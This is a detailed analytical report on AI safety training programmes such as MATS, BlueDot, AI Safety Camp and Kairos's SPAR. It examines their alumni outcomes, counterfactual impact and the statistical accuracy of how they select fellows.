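One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* said it was "very very obvious" that the typical fellow had become worse over several rounds. The commenter said that by the end of a recent programme, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd replied that this was wrong and that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding-test scores had all consistently risen. Kidd thought they disagreed because MATS had moved from theory towards experiments, so fellows now spend less time reading about strategy.

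MATS's own data do not support Kidd's claim about mentors' ratings. In the four programmes from summer 2024 to early 2026, the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and mentors rated 25% to 35% of fellows as high quality each time. The ratings give no sign that harder competition for places produced better fellows. They don't rule this out, because mentors may expect more as fellows improve, and the mentors themselves changed.

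Someone who had met MATS fellows from both summer 2023 and summer 2025 remembered more very weak people in the earlier group, but also more especially impressive ones. If this one person's impression is right, MATS got better at keeping out weak applicants without finding more exceptional ones. That would disappoint anyone who values talent searches because they think a few people matter most. Application forms and coding tests may be better at identifying people who can't do the work than at identifying future leaders.

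### Organisations founded by alumni

MATS lists Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs among the organisations its alumni founded (MATS). One fellow from the spring 2024 extension co-founded Decode Research. In the 2024 survey, founders of four organisations described MATS's contribution.

| Organisation | What its founder said about MATS |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | It would not exist without MATS |
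| Cadenza Labs | Probably no version of it would have happened otherwise |
| PRISM Eval | Possibly no version would have happened; MATS made it much better and brought it forward by more than six months |
| Timaeus | Something like its research agenda would probably have emerged anyway; MATS probably brought it forward by more than a year |

Marius Hobbhahn's statement about Apollo is the strongest of these. The claim for Timaeus, which Jesse Hoogland helped found, is more modest but more useful to a funder, because it distinguishes causing an organisation to exist from helping it start sooner. If Timaeus would have started a year later without MATS, MATS should get credit for roughly one year of its work rather than for the whole organisation.

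Hobbhahn also credited an earlier grant and other funders. The people most grateful to MATS were probably more likely to answer its survey.

MATS reports that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni became founders, counting only active AI safety start-ups (MATS). This is a better measure than counting every organisation alumni ever started, since some have stopped operating. For example, Athena, a mentorship programme for women founded by a MATS alumna, was not running when Kidd spoke to Haimes.

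In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd listed 16 successful AI safety organisations, and Apollo was the only one from the list of start-ups above. Kidd's list was informal, and many of the other start-ups are young. Still, the case that MATS has produced influential organisations rests heavily on one company. Anyone who believes returns are heavy-tailed would expect this, but it also means the value of the whole programme depends a great deal on whether Hobbhahn is right about what MATS did for Apollo.

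### Choosing the best people or helping people most

Kidd told Haimes that MATS aims to pick the best people, not "the people that we can have the largest delta for", meaning those whom the programme would change most. MATS therefore deliberately accepts applicants who might do well without it, so high success rates among its alumni are especially weak evidence that the programme caused their success.

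Fellows' own expectations suggest that some would have worked on alignment anyway. At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked them what they would probably be doing if it didn't exist. Of those fellows, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said alignment research with a mentor, and 21% said a job at a technology company unconnected with alignment. Up to 37% therefore expected to do alignment research that winter without MATS, though many of them would have had less help. The question covered only one winter, so the answers don't show how many of the rest would have entered the field a year or two later.

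Kidd defends the strategy by arguing that getting strong people into senior roles quickly helps everyone else. Kidd considers mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety, and says that many MATS fellows have later mentored at SPAR or AI Safety Camp. Hobbhahn returned to MATS and was mentoring fellows there in summer 2025. If one fellow later trains ten people, speeding up that fellow's career may be worth more than making a large difference to a weaker applicant. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how many alumni become mentors and how good their students are, and MATS hasn't published either figure.

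It would also help to know which alumni have done important research. Kidd suggested asking expert advisers to compare pairs of papers and turning their choices into a ranking, as chess ratings do with game results. MATS had collected some experts' favourite papers but had not done this thoroughly.

Even that ranking would come from people close to the programme. In the early days of MATS, Kidd chose mentors who worked in the same Berkeley office or whose writing had been a personal influence. Kidd found this too arbitrary and set up a committee of the kind of experts Open Philanthropy consulted when making grants. The committee helps choose mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and MATS also uses the committee's views to decide which employers count as good placements. If these experts share a mistaken view of which research matters, MATS could select for that view and then count the result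 as success.

Kidd acknowledges part of this difficulty, writing that short-term measures might be highly misleading because nobody can directly observe a reduction in the risk of human extinction. Kidd would like an independent evaluator of AI safety projects and would fund one if that didn't create an obvious conflict of interest.

### Other fellowships and the people who attend several

Applicants who don't get into MATS, or who would rather go elsewhere, now have many alternatives. The Astra fellowship is based in Berkeley, and Kidd recommends Pivotal and LASR Labs to people who can spend a few months in London. Anthropic runs its own fellowship. ARENA teaches the engineering skills that many such programmes expect, as Redwood Research's bootcamps did earlier.

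The records of these programmes are hard to compare with that of MATS. Redwood's bootcamps and MATS each received too few mentions in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey to support a ranking. Job placement rates would not settle the comparison either, because teaching programmes such as ARENA may send their best graduates to another fellowship, which would lower their placement rates even if the teaching was excellent. One MATS alumnus wished they had waited a year to attend, because they had since learned more about machine learning at ARENA.

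How much difference a fellowship makes also depends on what its fellows would otherwise have done. One MATS fellow from winter 2023–24 said that without MATS they would have attended Astra, and without either they would have continued their doctoral research. Closing MATS would probably have changed little for this person unless Astra had closed too. As more fellowships open, each becomes easier to replace, even if its alumni do just as well as before.

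Clay's data on 647 alumni give some idea of how people move between fellowships. The table shows the six fellowships with more than 50 alumni in the data. GovAI and Talos focus on policy, while MATS and Apart focus mainly on technical research. ERA and Pivotal cover both.

| Fellowship | Alumni in the data | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15% | 7% |
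| GovAI | 118 | 13% | 10% |
| ERA | 84 | 10% | 20% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 12% | 15% |
| Talos | 62 | 18% | 19% |
| Apart | 52 | 12% | 17% |
| All nine fellowships | 647 | 12% | 11% |

ERA looks like an earlier step than MATS, since about twice as many of its alumni went on to another fellowship as came from one. Clay found this somewhat surprising because ERA is about as competitive as most other fellowships. The pattern could partly reflect when fellows attended, since recent fellows have had less time to do anything afterwards.

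Clay thought it inefficient that 11% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards, since all nine programmes should be able to lead straight to a job. A commenter disagreed, saying that some people may need six months of funding and mentorship to change careers while others need three. Both could be right, because the data don't distinguish people who needed more training from people who couldn't find a job.

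Only 12% of successful applicants had attended another fellowship first. Many of the others had probably taken a course or joined a university group, which the count mostly leaves out. Selective fellowships therefore do not depend mainly on one another for applicants, but they may depend heavily on broader programmes, as MATS did when it found its first five fellows.

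## Wide programmes: university groups, online courses and part-time projects

The organisers of university groups, online courses and part-time projects know much less about their alumni than MATS does. Two evaluations, one of BlueDot's course and one of AI Safety Camp, estimated the share of participants who entered AI safety because of the programme. Both put it between 5% and 10%, on weak evidence.

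### From a reading group to a course

In the simplest reading groups, everyone reads a paper or blog post and then meets to discuss it. The AI safety group in Cambridge worked this way in 2020. According to EA Cambridge, it was the only regular AI safety activity in the city, so it mixed complete beginners with people who knew the field well. The beginners had large gaps in their knowledge, and the experts learned little.

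Early in 2021, Richard Ngo and Evan Hubinger tried out Ngo's curriculum, an ordered set of readings, on ten leaders of local AI safety groups, who could then lead discussions themselves. In the summer round, students read for about two hours a week and talked with a facilitator for an hour and a half. The organisers grouped people by how much they already knew. Students who wanted to could then spend about ten hours on a project of their own. EA Cambridge offered the materials to any local group, so student clubs could run the course without designing their own.

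About 120 of the 168 participants (71%) came to at least three quarters of the discussions, and 83 filled in the feedback form. On average, these 83 thought the course had made them 10% more likely to pursue a career in AI safety. If that means ten percentage points, it adds up to about eight more people pursuing such careers. Respondents reported both their earlier and their current intentions on this form, after the course. EA Cambridge preferred this to taking the earlier intentions from application forms, because applicants have a reason to sound committed. However, people may misremember what they intended two months earlier.

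Student clubs now teach this kind of material on a much larger scale. By late 2025 Kairos had given more than $1.4 million to its network of nearly 100 AI safety groups, or about $14,000 per group. CEA found that in effective altruism groups with an introductory programme, an average of 26 people completed it each year. If the AI safety groups matched that average, about 2,600 people a year would complete a programme. Clubs have difficulty tracking what participants go on to do, because the students who kept the membership list will usually have graduated before participants' careers have developed enough to assess.

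### BlueDot's 2022 students two years later

BlueDot accepted 342 of 450 applicants for its 2022 course on AI alignment, which cost £440 per student. About two years later, staff searched for each of the 342 on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, and sent out a survey.

Only 18 of the 342 students had been working on AI safety when BlueDot accepted them. By 2024, 123 (36%) were doing so more or less full time. BlueDot didn't claim that the course had caused the whole increase of 105. In their applications, 85 of the 105 had said they wanted to work on AI safety and had at least tentative plans. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot thought most of them would not have entered the field without the course. By this estimate, the course redirected the careers of at most 6% of its students, at a cost of at least £7,500 per redirected career.

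The true number could be higher or lower. All 20 had applied for a course on AI alignment, so some were probably more interested than their forms suggested. But some of the 85 might have given up without the course, since it's much easier to want a career in AI safety than to start one. BlueDot says the course helped the 85 find useful jobs sooner, but doesn't estimate how much sooner.

The denominator is also uncertain, because in 2022 BlueDot didn't know who attended each session. The 342 people include some who dropped out or perhaps never started, so the share among those who finished was probably higher than 36%.

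### The claim that a quarter of graduates find impactful roles

BlueDot Impact now advertises a different figure, that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of completing a course. It doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted. The claim appeared without these details earlier in 2026, and it hadn't changed when it appeared beside application deadlines for November.

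The figure probably doesn't mean that a quarter of everyone BlueDot Impact has trained went on to work in AI safety. BlueDot's *About us* puts the number of people trained at more than 10,000, and a quarter of them would be more than 2,500. But BlueDot also puts the number of people working to make AI go well at only a few thousand, and its courses are unlikely to have supplied most of them. More likely, BlueDot counts far fewer people as graduates than as trained, or counts jobs outside AI safety, such as in biosecurity, which it also teaches. It may also count people who already had a relevant job when they enrolled.

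The 2022 results are a poor substitute, because BlueDot has changed so much since. Its timeline lists 400 participants for 2022, 900 for 2023 and 3,500 for 2024. Whether those are yearly figures or running totals, more than half of the 10,000 must have taken a course in 2025 or 2026. BlueDot now pays its facilitators and breaks up groups that too few people attend. These changes should help, but students who came when the course was small and obscure may have been more committed than those who come now.

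BlueDot has also begun to pay people to change careers, with grants of $20,000 to $200,000. If a student takes the course, gets a grant and leaves a job to work on AI safety, a placement rate for the course will include the effect of the grant. It will also include the effect of any later training. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, the page for one of its specialist courses, lists MATS, SPAR, ARENA and five other fellowships that alumni have joined.

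### AI Safety Camp's outside evaluation

AI Safety Camp gives newcomers a research project instead of a reading list. Unusually, its organisers paid another organisation, Arb Research, to evaluate the programme. Arb wasn't entirely independent, since both its directors had attended the camp, including Yagudin, who wrote the report with Holton, and the camp's organisers commented on the report before it was published. But Holton, who led the investigation, had expected virtually all participants to be on their way into AI safety already, and was surprised by how many seemed to have changed direction.

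Arb surveyed people from every camp and received 24 replies, about a tenth of all participants. It also traced 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, whether or not they had replied. Tracing is the better method because it doesn't depend on who chooses to reply.

Of the 101, Arb found 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp and something afterwards, not counting work from the camp project itself. Thirteen of them already had research experience in AI or a related field and might well have moved into AI safety anyway, so Arb removed them, leaving eight.

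| Estimate | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traced participants who published on AI for the first time after the camp | 21 of 101 | 21% |
| Survey respondents who said the camp was pivotal | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| First-time authors without earlier research experience | 8 of 101 | 8% |
| Survey respondents who said it was pivotal, if it was pivotal for no one else | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Holton and Yagudin preferred the 8% estimate and were 70% confident that the true rate was between 5% and 10%. That range seems a little too narrow, because with only eight cases, chance alone would allow a rate from about 4% to 15%. Success is also loosely defined. A paper on AI in general could count, but useful safety work that wasn't published wouldn't. Having no research experience doesn't prove that someone needed the camp, and Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that it attracts people who are already interested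 and might have found another way into the field.

The estimated cost per new researcher is based on the organisers' proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and an assumed 100 participants. At a 10% success rate and the smaller budget, each new researcher costs $6,000. At 5% and the larger budget, the cost is $60,000. Most of this tenfold range comes from the budget, so using actual spending, which the organisers know, would narrow it considerably.

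Arb found that a fund which often supports newcomers paid people an average of $53,000 a year while they learned the skills for AI safety work. The camp appears much cheaper, but the two are hard to compare because the camp works with people at an earlier stage, and some of them will need such a grant before they can do research for a living.

### Kairos's count of 80 people

Kairos runs SPAR and supports university groups through Pathfinder. Kairos (2026) reports a "shallow retrospective" on all its alumni. Staff started from past programme records and had an AI agent search for people who now had full-time jobs in AI safety. They then checked each result by hand and kept about 80 people whose jobs they could confirm and whose employers they considered committed to AI safety or policy.

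Kairos didn't publish the total number of participants alongside this count, so the hit rate can only be estimated. In October 2025 Kairos said it had trained more than 600 people since its founding in 2024. That figure may or may not include the autumn 2025 programmes, which were under way at the time. The size of SPAR's spring 2026 round isn't public, but it was probably between the previous autumn's 309 participants and the 500 or more Kairos expected in the following round. Pathfinder would add about 100 group organisers.

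| Who counts as a participant | Estimated participants | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| People trained by October 2025 | 600 | 13% |
| The same, plus spring 2026 | 1,000–1,200 | 7–8% |
| The same, plus autumn 2025 if the 600 left it out | 1,400–1,600 | 5–6% |

The middle row is the best guess, but anything from 5% to 13% is plausible. Some people attended more than one round or programme, so counting each person once would reduce the number of participants and raise the rate.

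Recent participants lower the rate. Someone who finished a SPAR project in spring 2026 had only a few months to find a full-time job before Kairos checked, and many in that round were presumably still students. Because the programmes have grown so fast, recent participants make up a large part of the total. The first row avoids most of this problem, but it overstates the rate if some of the 80 came from the spring 2026 round.

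People the search missed also lower the figure. The agent could easily miss anyone with a common name, a new job or no public profile, and the manual check could only remove wrong matches. If the search missed a third of those who qualified, the true number would be 120 and the middle row would rise to between 10% and 12%. Kairos calls the 80 a conservative estimate.

These figures are also weak evidence about ordinary members of university groups, because Pathfinder's participants are the students who run the groups. These students have already shown unusual commitment, and Kairos didn't trace the much larger number who came to their meetings.

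Kairos believes it was the main route into AI safety for a "very large fraction" of the 80. Its reasons are that it mostly reaches people early, that many of them had attended no other organisation's programmes, and that it surveys participants before and after. The lack of other programmes is less persuasive than it sounds, because programme records don't show the books, friends and years of reading blogs that came first in many of the career stories.

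The next table sets the three programmes' results side by side.

| Programme | Participants | Later in the field | Entered because of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 course | 342 | 123 (36%) | At most 20 (6%) |
| AI Safety Camp, camps 4–6 | 101 | 21 new authors (21%) | 8 (8%) |
| Kairos, all programmes | About 1,000–1,200 | About 80 (7–8%) | A "very large fraction" of the 80 |

BlueDot's 36% and Kairos's 7–8% aren't evidence that BlueDot's course was better. BlueDot waited about two years before counting and accepted any roughly full-time work on AI safety, while Kairos counted some people after a few months and was strict about which employers qualified. The gap between the last two columns matters more to a funder. BlueDot estimates that about six times as many of its students ended up in the field as entered it because of the course. Organisers who publish only the larger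 number could be overstating their programme's effect by a similar amount.

Kairos's rate is also far below the 80% that MATS reports for its earlier alumni, but the number of people entering the field may be similar. At an 80% success rate, a MATS programme of 98 people would put about 78 into the field, almost exactly as many as Kairos found among its thousand or more. Some people may appear in both totals, since *Where do AI safety fellows go?* found that some fellows had moved between SPAR and MATS. Which programme is the better use of a funder's money depends on what each one cost and how many of these people would have entered the field anyway.

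### Concentrating on the top tenth

Kairos assumes that a few participants will produce a disproportionate share of the impact, so it concentrates on roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants, which would have been about 31 of the 309 in autumn 2025. That is about as many people as SPARC admits in a year.

SPAR can therefore work as a talent search, because its mentors can watch someone do research for three months before anyone decides whether that person is exceptional. SPARC's organisers choose students from written answers and perhaps a short conversation. A funder who cares only about the top tenth of SPAR's participants is paying for the other 278 places mainly to get this better information, although some of those 278 will also do useful work.

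Kairos sees a major bottleneck in getting this information to people who can use it, because organisations that train people have no good way to tell each other, or employers, whom they have spotted. It is building a shared database, Talent Commons, in which participants can see their own profiles, add to them or opt out. The database could make broad programmes much more useful for finding talent, but it could also make early mistakes more damaging if one mentor's poor opinion of someone is passed from programme to programme.

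Kairos now expects its best participants to take five to nine months to start doing useful work, where it used to expect one to three years. It thinks the main reason is that people feel more urgency, enough that some drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. The estimate covers only people Kairos had picked out as promising, and it may have picked some of them partly because they were moving fast. Kairos also doesn't say how many people left a degree and then found no job, which would be important to know.

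Kairos could test its approach by checking how many of the 80 it had placed in the top tenth at the time, and it probably already has the records to do so. If it had placed most of them there, a broad programme is a good way to find talent. If the 80 were spread evenly across the ratings, Kairos learned very little from three months of observation about who would succeed.

ML4Good applies a similar belief about talent to a much shorter programme. It runs free eight-day residential bootcamps, with one track for technical work and another for governance and strategy. Each bootcamp has about 20 places and attracts 130 to 150 applicants, about 40 of whom get an interview. Someone who had rated hundreds of applicants for such courses said their rough impression was that the best three people in a group of 15 often had more impact than the other 12 combined. On that view, bootcamps offer most of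 their places because nobody can predict which few participants will have the most impact.

ML4Good published an impact assessment in 2026, prompted by the audit that found no comparison groups. It reports how many alumni answered its survey, estimates results for those who didn't, gives the full cost per outcome and explains the weaknesses of its method. ML4Good chose its measures of success before surveying alumni, which makes it harder to pick flattering ones afterwards, but it didn't choose them before the bootcamps. BlueDot did none of this for its 25% figure. ML4Good still has no information on rejected applicants, which it says it will try to collect for its next group.

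### More applications, and more weak ones

Kairos reports that as applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000, the number of strong ones also grew, but more slowly. It gives no figures for quality. As a hypothetical example, if 480 of the 2,400 applicants had been strong (20%) and that number then grew by half, there would be 720 strong applicants among the 6,000 (12%). SPAR would have more strong applicants to choose from but would have to read about eight applications to find each one, up from five.

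Kairos has responded by automating much of its screening. This keeps costs down, but it also means that Kairos makes more of its decisions before a mentor has seen any of an applicant's work. A broad programme should be able to discover unusual applicants who look weak on paper, but SPAR can do that only if it admits them.

The new applicants may also differ from earlier ones. Many told Kairos they were drawn in by recent events such as the arrival of Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Earlier entrants more often came through effective altruism or years of reading. People who respond to the news could be more committed or less, and the 80 successes don't help much in predicting which, because nearly all of them came from earlier rounds.

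Kairos plans to spend more on computing for SPAR and to hire research managers to support participants and the less experienced mentors. It is also putting more money into short residential workshops, and expected to hold six between June and November 2026, each with about 30 people. Kairos considers these workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already heard about AI safety to start working on it full time. If it is right, reading groups and courses may be useful mainly because they supply people who are ready for a workshop.

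### How many became influential

None of these counts measures influence, and having a job at an AI safety organisation is very different from leading one. Holton and Yagudin come closest to measuring influence, because they name the people they considered most successful. Among survey respondents who said AI Safety Camp was pivotal, they chose Lucius Bushnaq, a research scientist at Apollo Research. Among the eight people who seemed to have changed direction, they chose Alex Mallen, then at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. They described Fabien Roger of Redwood Research as typical of those eight.

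These are good results for a cheap online programme, but the evaluation shows only that former participants were working as researchers, not that others had built on an agenda or organisation they led. Its example of a typical survey respondent who owed his start to the camp was Gavin Leech, who was studying for a doctorate in AI. Leech is also a director of Arb, which carried out the evaluation.

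The camp has a better claim to influence through its alumni's later collaborations. Its organisers say alumni co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, a paper on AI systems that stay competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. Respondents also listed Apollo Research and AI Safety Fundamentals, the former name of BlueDot's course, among projects they had worked on with people from the camp. The typical respondent had been in touch with five other participants since the camp. Counting individual careers would miss most of this, though it is unclear how much Apollo Research or AI Safety Fundamentals depended on people having met at the camp.

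University groups also have known successes, including Wu, Kaufman and Nadeau, who all came through student groups at Harvard. Bergal's career stories don't give the number of members in those groups, so it's unclear whether three is an unusually large share.

Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, may be the most influential person to have come out of the online course, but he is only one example and was already interested in AI safety.

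Even a very good broad programme would produce few leaders. If 1 in 20 of Kairos's 80 eventually led something important, that would be four people out of a thousand or more participants. Another programme of the same quality could easily have two or seven by chance. It might also take ten years to find out, and most of these programmes' alumni joined after 2021. So the small number of leaders they have produced so far is weak evidence against them, just as it was for MATS.

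Influence can also be harmful. A reader asked Kairos how it would stop people it trained from helping AI companies move faster. Someone who runs a university group replied that training one person who makes AI more capable for every one who works on safety would probably still be worthwhile, because far fewer people work on safety. If there were 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, adding ten to each group would increase the number of capabilities researchers by about 1% and the number of safety researchers by 10%.

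The first reader wasn't satisfied, and the arithmetic is inconclusive. Extra safety researchers might also speed up progress if AI companies can release more powerful systems only once they are safe enough to sell. Kairos's screening is meant to favour people who care about the outcome, and the group organiser thought it did this well. Kairos reported how many alumni had gone into safety jobs but not how many had gone to work on capabilities, so outsiders can't tell how close the real ratio is to one to one.

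## How well early assessments predict later performance

A talent search can find future leaders more often than random selection only if its organisers can recognise promise before there are results to judge. If their early assessments were perfect, they would not need to admit hundreds of people to find the best few, although a broad programme might still teach those people something.

Researchers usually measure an assessment's accuracy by the correlation between the ratings people first receive and their later performance. A correlation of 0 means the ratings don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it exactly.

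### How many future leaders a search would catch

Suppose 10,000 people might do AI safety research, and 100 of them (the top 1%) will eventually do the best work. Selectors rate all 10,000 and admit those with the highest ratings. If ratings and later performance follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, the correlation between them determines how many of the 100 get in.

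With a correlation of 0.5 between early ratings and later performance, 36% of the people who eventually perform in the top 1% would have been rated in the top 5%. Someone who just makes the top 1% performs 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and their expected rating is half that, or 1.16. The top 5% of ratings starts at 1.64. Ratings vary around their expected value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87, so this person has a 29% chance of being rated in the top 5%. Stronger performers have a better chance, which makes the average for the whole top 1% higher.

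The table gives the share of the eventual top 1% that a programme would admit.

| Correlation | Admit the top 1% | Admit the top 5% | Admit the top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 19% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 36% | 77% |
| 0.7 | 27% | 61% | 95% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a programme with 500 places finds 36 of the 100 future leaders, or one for every 14 places. Adding another 2,000 places finds 41 more, or one for every 49. The narrow programme finds many more leaders per place but misses almost two thirds of them. Whether 41 more leaders justify 2,000 more places depends on what a place costs.

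As the correlation between early assessments and later performance rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the number of future leaders in the first 500 places goes from 19 to 36 to 61. The number in the next 2,000 places changes surprisingly little, from 36 to 41 to 34. So evidence that selectors predict well is a reason to fund a search, but within this range of correlations it gives little reason to turn down a wider intake.

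These figures depend only on people's rank order, so they hold even if the best careers are worth thousands of times more than ordinary ones. Selectors are better at identifying the most extreme performers. At a correlation of 0.5, the top 5% of ratings would include about half of the eventual top 0.1%. Real prodigies may also stand out more than a bell curve implies, in which case a search would find more of them than the table shows. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that all 10,000 people apply.

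### Predicting whom mentors would choose

The most detailed evidence on prediction within AI safety comes from the 2026 analyses of how MATS selects its fellows. In summer 2026, applicants to the largest track, which covered experimental research, received a composite score that combined a language model's grades for research skills (weighted 50%), technical ability (35%) and soft skills (15%). This score largely decided who became a finalist, and mentors could then rank the finalists.

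MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* measures the score's accuracy with the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect predictor would give 1.

The AUC was 0.82 across all 1,683 applicants to the track, but only 0.68 among the 791 finalists (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.72). The finalist figure is the fairer one. The figure for all applicants is higher partly because MATS used the score to decide whose applications mentors would see, and mentors couldn't rank applicants they never saw.

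Dividing the number of people ranked by the number of finalists at each score level also removes most of this effect. Mentors ranked about 5% of the finalists whose scores were in the lowest fifth of applicants, and 29% of those in the highest fifth. The score was clearly useful, although mentors passed over most of the highest-scoring finalists.

MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends rejecting finalists below roughly the 30th or 40th percentile, on the grounds that they had almost no chance. The accompanying table contradicts this. Mentors ranked 19% of the lowest tenth of finalists, 7% of the next tenth, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth. Those percentages work out to 33 of the 130 people mentors ranked, so a cutoff at the 40th percentile would have removed a quarter of the people mentors wanted. Some of the 33 had probably reached mentors by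 a route that bypassed the score, but a strict cutoff would close such routes too.

Predicting mentors' choices is also easier than predicting good research. Mentors' choices and the score are both based largely on applications, so they could agree simply because an impressive CV helps with both.

### Predicting how fellows would perform

At the end of earlier programmes, mentors rated fellows on their knowledge of the research area, how well they carried out research, their knowledge of AI safety and their commitment to its aims. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests how well information from the application predicted the average of these ratings. It reports the share of variance in the ratings that the application explains, which is 0% if the application doesn't help predict them and 100% if it predicts every rating exactly.

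| Programme | Fellows | Variance explained | Expected from useless features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 57 | 8% | 9% |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 34% | 14% |
| Early 2026 | 55 | 26% | 17% |

MATS's written summary gives the share as under 25% in every programme, but two of the three figures in its table are higher. The corresponding correlations are 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51, so selection at MATS would fall roughly between the 0.3 and 0.5 rows of the earlier table, or a little above.

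The last column is a reason to lower those estimates. A regression's weights are fitted to the fellows already in the data, so even random numbers will seem to explain some of the variance. MATS appears to have used five features for the first programme and nine for each of the others. With so few fellows, five random features would explain about 9% of the variance on average, slightly more than the real ones did in winter 2024–25. The standard adjustment for this reduces the three results to about 0%, 23% and 12%.

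The results also change with the choice of fellows and features. In *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, MATS used a somewhat different set of features on 86 fellows from summer 2025 and explained 20% of the variance instead of 34%. In the same analysis, four scores from human reviewers explained 16% and 18% of the variance in two programmes, while counts of the skills that a language model found in a CV explained 5% and 6%. MATS acknowledges that the comparison is unfair to its newer system, which does more than count skills. But the result should still worry any programme that is automating its screening to cope with many applications.

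Past publications were the most consistent predictor. MATS found that reviewers' scores for an applicant's publication record predicted who would publish after the programme with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.78, though this was again measured on the same people used to fit the model. The result supports searching among doctoral students and working researchers, who already have papers that reviewers can judge.

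Mentors' ratings are themselves an imperfect measure of performance. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single general factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation across the four dimensions mentors rated. Fellows who are good at one thing may well be good at the others, but MATS suspects a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression of a fellow colours every rating. Even a perfect application form couldn't predict the part of a rating that comes from a mentor's mood or a badly chosen project. Ratings also reflect only a few months of work, which is a small part of a career.

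It also isn't known whether the new composite score predicts performance. MATS produced these analyses in May 2026, before mentors had rated any of the fellows selected partly on that score.

### Why studying only the people admitted can mislead

MATS can compare applications with performance only for people it admitted, who had already passed several filters. This causes range restriction, which weakens a correlation because the people left in the data resemble each other. Height matters a lot in basketball, but it is a much poorer guide to who plays best among professionals, because nearly all of them are very tall.

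If selectors chose people using the score itself, a standard formula estimates the correlation among all applicants:

R = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among the people admitted, R is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those admitted. If a programme admits the top 5%, the standard deviation among those admitted is about 37% of that among all applicants, so u is about 2.7. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as 0.21 among those admitted, and the formula converts 0.21 back to 0.5. The variance explained would appear to fall from 25% to about 4%, making a useful assessment look almost worthless.

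The formula assumes that performance rises in a straight line with the score and varies equally around that line at every score. It also requires the spread of scores in both groups, which MATS has not published.

Range restriction matters when interpreting what MATS calls its coding test paradox. In *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, scores on a standard coding test predicted who would get into three programmes, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78. Among the fellows, the same scores correlated with mentors' ratings at −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS took this as significant evidence against using the test in selection.

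The average correlation across these 198 fellows is about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.14. Range restriction alone can't fully explain a negative correlation, because it would shrink a positive one towards zero without reversing it. But selection can also produce a negative correlation through an effect known as Berkson's paradox. Suppose MATS admits people who are strong in either coding or research. A weak coder would then need to be strong in research to get in, while a strong coder would not. Coding skill could therefore appear useless or even harmful among fellows, even if better coders do better research in the applicant pool as a whole.

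MATS's data can't distinguish this from a test that really is useless. In summer 2026, MATS sent mentors 14 applicants whose composite scores were too low to advance, because their coding scores were in the top 10%. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the normal way. Mentors evidently liked something about the strong coders, and their later ratings of those five would be a better test than the existing correlations.

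### A test that MATS did not design

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run one of the research groups that MATS applicants can join, and they set their own five-hour engineering task. MATS could therefore compare its composite score with a measure that other organisations designed. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the two scores among the 87 finalists who completed the task, with a 95% interval of −0.17 to 0.26.

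This result is weaker evidence against the score than it looks, because all 87 had already passed several stages of selection. If scores varied twice as much among all applicants as among these 87, correcting for this selection would raise the estimate only to about 0.09, but would widen the interval to roughly −0.33 to 0.48. (These are rank correlations, to which the correction formula applies only approximately.) The score could therefore be useless or fairly good at predicting engineering ability. The task also tested engineering, while half of the composite's weight is on research skills, so even a true correlation of zero wouldn't show that the score fails to predict good research.

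### People whom the score would have rejected

Neel Nanda runs his own selection process alongside the MATS one, so some applicants had a second way in. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows 23 of his trainees who also went through the normal process. Nine passed the stage that used the composite score and 14 failed it. Five of the nine who passed (56%) and eight of the 14 who failed (57%) received a ranking from at least one mentor, compared with 19% of finalists overall.

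Among Nanda's trainees, then, the score made no difference to who succeeded. With only 14 people, the true rate behind the 57% could easily be anywhere from 33% to 79%. A more basic problem is that Nanda himself may have been the mentor who ranked these eight. If so, the result shows that he stood by his own trainees, and a comparison with the score would require someone else to judge their research.

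MATS concludes that its score correctly identified the 14 as below the bar, but this is true by definition, since the score sets the bar. The cutoff MATS gives, 0.00, can't be right, because the group averaged 2.12 and failed. Nanda may have learned things from working with these people that were missing from their applications. If so, this is evidence for adding a short trial rather than a more elaborate application form.

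### First impressions of junior researchers

An experienced researcher's impression from a conversation might be more accurate than a score on paper. Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) includes some evidence on this from an anonymous senior safety researcher. The researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already wanted to work on AI safety. They gave each person two scores out of ten, one for how promising the person had seemed when they met and one for how promising the person seemed at the time of scoring.

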